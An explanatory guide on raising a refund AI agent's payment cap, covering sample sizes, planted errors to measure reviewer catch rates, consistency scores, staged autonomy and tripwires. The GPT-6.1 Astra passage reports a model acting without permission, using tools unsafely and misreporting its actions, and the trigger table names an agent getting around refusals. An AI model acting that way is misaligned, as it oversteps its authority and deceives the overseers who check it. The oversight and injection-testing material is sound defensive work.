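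### Which refunds count

The rule assumes the refunds are independent and resemble the ones the agent will make later. If a billing fault leads 40 customers to ask for the same refund on the same day, those refunds should count more like one case than 40.

The refunds also have to come from the $200 to $500 band. Norwick's agent has made thousands of smaller ones, but those mostly return a single monthly payment. A $400 refund is more likely to involve an annual plan that the customer cancelled halfway, so the agent has to calculate the unused part. Even within the band, most refunds may be close to $200. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 90 of the 450 clean refunds were above $400, the upper bound for that group would be 3.3%.

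Norwick has to judge the agent by what it proposed, not by what the company finally paid. If the agent proposed $400 and the employee corrected it to $240, the customer received the right amount, but the agent still made an error.

Someone other than the approver must check the refunds, because an approver who missed an error once will probably miss it again. Even a careful checker misses some errors, so if the checker finds 90% of them, Norwick needs 500 clean refunds instead of 450.

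Some errors appear only later. If a refund goes to the wrong customer, the right one may complain or dispute the original charge through their bank weeks later. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no adverse events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Norwick can look up how long past complaints and chargebacks took to arrive. If nearly all came within 90 days, it should count only refunds that are at least 90 days old.

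If three of Norwick's four daily refunds above $200 are for $500 or less, collecting 450 of them takes 150 days and the last ones need another 90 days to age, so the whole process takes about eight months.

### What a high approval rate can hide

The approval rate doesn't show how many errors the agent makes, because employees approve the errors they miss. Suppose employees approved 997 of 1,000 proposed refunds, a rate of 99.7%, and correctly refused the other three. If they catch 60% of errors, the agent made about five errors and two got through. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it made about 22 and 19 got through.

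Ramp, the card company, has an agent that approves employees' expenses. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* reports that finance teams often approved reasonable expenses that broke the written policy. An agent that learned from those decisions could have become too lenient. According to ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a summary of a talk by Ramp, some approvers did not know the policy, and others made lazy decisions, especially at weekends. Ramp's staff therefore met weekly to label expenses themselves, and tested the agent against those labels.

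Norwick can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some. The software adds a wrong refund to the review queue about once a day and records whether the employee stops it. The software must block the payment even if the employee approves it. After 50 days, an employee who has stopped 30 of 50 planted refunds has a measured catch rate of 60%, though the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%.

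The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as duplicates, refunds to the wrong customer and refunds outside the policy. A $5,000 refund on a $50 invoice would be too easy to catch and would overstate how well reviewers perform. Norwick should tell its reviewers that the tests exist, but not when they will happen. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, which is good as long as the tests continue.

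In a blind re-check, a second employee judges a sample of proposed refunds without seeing the first employee's decisions. If the second employee finds ten wrong proposals and the first had stopped six of them, the catch rate is about 60%. This overestimates the rate if both tend to miss the same errors. A re-check also takes a lot of work, because at a 1% error rate the second employee has to read about 1,000 proposals to find ten wrong ones. But it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

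Norwick should measure each reviewer's accuracy separately. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged the same medical cases. They recognised an estimated 65% of adverse events on average, but individual rates ranged from 5.6% to 93.1%. They also wrongly labelled an average of 18% of the other cases as adverse events. If Norwick's checker disputes a refund, a third person should therefore decide whether the refund was wrong before Norwick counts it against the agent.

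### Repeating the same refund

Each of the 450 refunds is a single attempt, and the agent might handle the same request differently next time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this consistency, called pass^k, using simulated customers who ask for things like returns and flight changes. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%, if the attempts are independent.

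To estimate pass^k for a task, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 70%.

The table gives recent scores on two tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results for somewhat older models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

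| Model | Test | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 47.5% of 20 |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 17.6% of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 51.7% | 10.9% of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | τ²-bench | 90% | 82% of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ²-bench | 86% | 76% of 3 |

(The last column gives the share of tasks on which all 20, or all three, attempts succeeded.)

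Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half the tasks. That would almost never happen if its single-attempt score of 66.5% were its chance of success on every task, so its failures are concentrated in the other tasks. A company can therefore send the difficult kinds of refund to review and leave the rest to the agent. Kimi-K3's single-attempt score is only nine points lower, but its failures are spread over many more tasks, so the tasks that need review are harder to separate from the rest.

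Scores also depend on whether the agent has the rules it needs. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best models' published scores were around 25% on one attempt in a banking version of τ-bench that withholds the policy. Scores rose to about 40% when the prompt included the necessary documents.

An agent can fail a task without making a wrong payment. Li and colleagues classified 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures as problems with tools, such as not recovering from an error message. Only 2% were wrong changes to a record, or about 0.7% of all attempts. That is probably a minimum, since each failure received only one label. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation among the rules it checked on τ-bench.

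Norwick can run its own version of the test by giving the agent 20 typical refund requests, eight times each, in a copy of its systems that cannot pay anyone. If the agent handles 18 of them correctly every time but fails the other two half the time, requests like those two should stay in review. Norwick should check the expected answers first, because Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks after other researchers found errors in them.

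### From draft to autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot into production. At Norwick, refunds between $200 and $500 would go through four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | An employee makes each refund | 180 clean drafts, which Norwick collected in the first week |
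| Review | The agent pays after approval | 450 clean refunds from the band, checked independently and at least 90 days old |
| Autonomous, full audit | The agent pays, and an employee checks every refund the next working day | A month without a reason to go back |
| Autonomous, sampled audit | An employee checks a random third | None |

The sample size determines how soon Norwick notices a change in the error rate. If the rate rose to 5%, an employee who checked all three daily refunds would find the first wrong one after about a week on average. An employee who checked one a day would need about 20 days, by which time the agent would have made about three wrong refunds. The software should pick the sample at random after the agent has paid. Employees can also check suspicious refunds, but those checks should not count toward the error rate.

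Norwick should change one limit at a time. If it raised the refund cap, allowed small supplier payments and shortened the email delay in the same week, it could not tell which change had caused a loss.

Some limits depend on each other, however. Norwick also limits refunds to $200 per customer over 90 days, which would block every refund in the new band, so it has to raise that limit to $500 at the same time. The daily cap of $2,000 can stay, and the finance manager can decide about it later. The agent already pays out about $1,200 a day, and three more refunds averaging $300 would bring that to $2,100, so on many days an employee would have to handle the last refund, which is a small inconvenience. The rule that sends any refund above three months' subscription to review should also stay, so the new cap will mainly help customers on expensive plans.

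### Events that lower the cap

Medical researchers often decide in advance how many injuries will prompt a review of whether to continue a trial. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial in patients with multiple sclerosis, set 4% as the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events. The investigators would reconsider the trial once the probability that the rate exceeded 4% reached 90%. Two events among the first 13 to 27 patients would prompt this review, as would three among the first 28 to 44.

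With Norwick's maximum of 0.67%, the same method gives two wrong refunds among the first 160 that an employee audits, three among 260 or four among 360. Norwick adds some events that require no counting:

| Event | Immediate change |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds reach the number set in advance | Refunds above $200 return to review |
| A refund goes to the wrong customer | All refunds go to review until someone finds the cause |
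| The agent tries to get around a refusal, or misreports what it did | The agent may only look up records and write drafts |
| Customer data reaches the wrong person | Every email waits for approval |
| Nobody has done the audit for two weeks | Refunds above $200 return to review |
| Reviewers stop fewer than 40% of planted errors | Payments in review move to the draft tier |

Software should tighten the limits when it can detect an event that calls for it, and employees need a control for tightening them in other cases. An unnecessary review costs Norwick about $2.50, including the cost of occasional wrong refusals, so Norwick can tighten the limits before it investigates.

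### A new model, prompt or tool

The 450 refunds are evidence about one version of the agent. If Norwick switches to a newer model, the error rate could rise.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model also did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

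The two changes may be connected. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. Persisting after a failed refund is useful if the payment service was briefly down, but dangerous if the tool blocked the refund because of the cap.

OpenAI caught this problem before release, but a released model can also do worse than an older one at a company's own work. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3% of the business tasks on one attempt, while the older GPT-5.4 completed 65.4%.

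Changes to the prompt or tools can have similar effects. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models gave different results when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. ZenML reports that extra context or tools sometimes made Ramp's agent worse, for example when the instructions for two tools conflicted.

Norwick should therefore restart the count after any such change. The agent makes 24 small refunds a day, so it can regain the $200 cap in about eight days. Regaining the $500 cap would take another eight months. AI companies release new models more often than that, so if Norwick always used the latest one, its agent would never qualify for the $500 cap.

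Norwick could stay on one version for as long as the provider offers it. It could also replay the same 450 requests to a new version in a test copy and compare its proposals with the verified answers. According to ZenML, Ramp started with five examples that its agent had to get right and added more over time. Its engineers run these tests before they change the model or the code. A replay without errors is good evidence if nobody adjusted the prompt to fit those cases, but it cannot show how customers would respond to the new version's questions. A replay may be enough after a small change to the prompt, but after a change of model, Norwick should also put the new version through a period of live review.

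### Prompt injection needs separate tests

A clean record is very weak evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection. If none of the 450 customers tried to manipulate the agent, their refunds don't show how it would respond to someone who did. Attackers choose their messages, so future attacks will not resemble a random sample of past email. The reliability measures used by Rabanser and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks.

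The refund cap is relatively safe to raise, because the money can go only to the card used for the purchase. Loosening the limits on new payees and outgoing data is dangerous, and a good record with refunds is not enough reason for Norwick to do it.

Norwick can test these limits by assuming that the model has already been misled and checking whether the tools still refuse. In a test copy, an engineer uses the agent's own credentials to request a payment to an unlisted account, an email to an address that is not on the customer's record, and more lookups than the daily limit allows. The tools must refuse every time. Because these tests check ordinary code, Norwick should treat any failure as a bug to fix rather than average it into an error rate. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes a tool or a permission.

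Ramp appears to take a similar approach. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), its co-founder Karim Atiyeh places the controls in payment authorization, above the agent, so that neither injected text nor a forged approval can override them.

Code alone is not enough where a limit depends on judging text, such as whether a reply might reveal another customer's data. Norwick would also need security testers to try to mislead the agent, and their results would be out of date when the model next changes. Until it has current results, replies in the agent's own words should stay in review.

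### How Ramp widened its agent's authority

Ramp has published several accounts of how its expense agent gained authority, though all the figures are Ramp's own claims. According to ZenML, the agent began with coffee bought with colleagues, because these purchases were small and finance teams considered them low-risk. At first it only made suggestions. Customers later asked for it to automatically approve small expenses, such as anything under $20, where it was mostly correct.

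Ramp then let each customer choose the limits. Its engineering post describes one setting that requires a person to review every expense above $50, and another that requires review only when the agent flags an expense as suspicious. Ramp often uses the looser setting itself, and says the agent fully handles more than 65% of its approvals. Customers can also set fixed rules, such as dollar limits and blocked vendors. The agent chooses between approving, rejecting and asking for review instead of giving a confidence score, because Ramp found that models almost always gave scores of 70% to 80%.

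Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* claims that customers save four to five hours a week, catch seven times as much spending that breaks their policies, and need people to judge only 10% to 15% of transactions. In a press release reproduced by TechIntelPro, the question-and-answer site Quora, which used to review every transaction by hand, reports 99% accuracy in expense approvals.

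None of these figures is enough to set a cap at Norwick. An accuracy of 99% means a 1% error rate, which on Norwick's assumptions supports a cap of $333, not $500. The release omits who checked the decisions and how large the wrong ones were. An agent that catches more violations may also still approve many bad expenses. And a wrongly approved expense is easier to correct than a wrong refund, because an employer can ask the employee to repay it.

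Ramp's current product also skips some of the steps that Ramp took. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* says that new customers who keep the standard settings may have automatic approval from the start, and it lists automatic approval below $1,000 as a common configuration. The page also describes a more careful method, in which a customer has a person review every test expense, compares the agent's decisions with the reviewers', and then allows automatic approval. A new customer should follow that method, because the agent has no track record with that customer's policy.

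Other payment companies also say that employees assess how the software performs before expanding its permissions, but they give no numbers (PYMNTS, *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, October 2026).

### The cost of waiting

Eight months is a long time to test a change that affects three refunds a day. If a thorough check takes six minutes, 450 checks cost $1,800. The higher cap would save Norwick at most $7.50 a day in reviews and wrong refusals, so recovering that cost would take at least another eight months. In the meantime, customers wait longer for their refunds.

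Review also doesn't stop every error. Suppose refunds in the band average $300 and 0.5% are wrong. Without review, Norwick loses an average of $1.50 per refund. With review, it loses $0.60 to errors and $2.50 to the review and wrong refusals, or $3.10 in total. Waiting for 450 refunds before raising the cap therefore costs about $720 more than raising it at once. If the error rate is 2% instead, raising it at once costs about $500 more than waiting. The difference is small in either case, and the $2,000 daily cap limits the loss on any one day.

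Ramp argues that manual review is itself a risk, because one approver accepts a seat upgrade, another rejects it and a third approves it to clear the queue. Ramp sells the alternative to manual review, but the results from Claude Code support the concern about tired reviewers. If the official process is too slow, employees may approve everything, which would in effect raise the cap and leave Norwick without a working review or a reliable record.

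These are good reasons to accept weaker evidence for refunds to the original card. The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is a convention. At 80%, Norwick would need about 240 clean refunds, which it could collect in 80 days. It could then raise the cap and check every refund the next morning while it waits to see whether problems emerge with the older ones. A larger company with 300 such refunds a day would have 450 in two days, but should spread its checks over several weeks to cover more than one billing cycle.

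The same argument does not apply to new payees or customer data, where a single mistake can do lasting harm.
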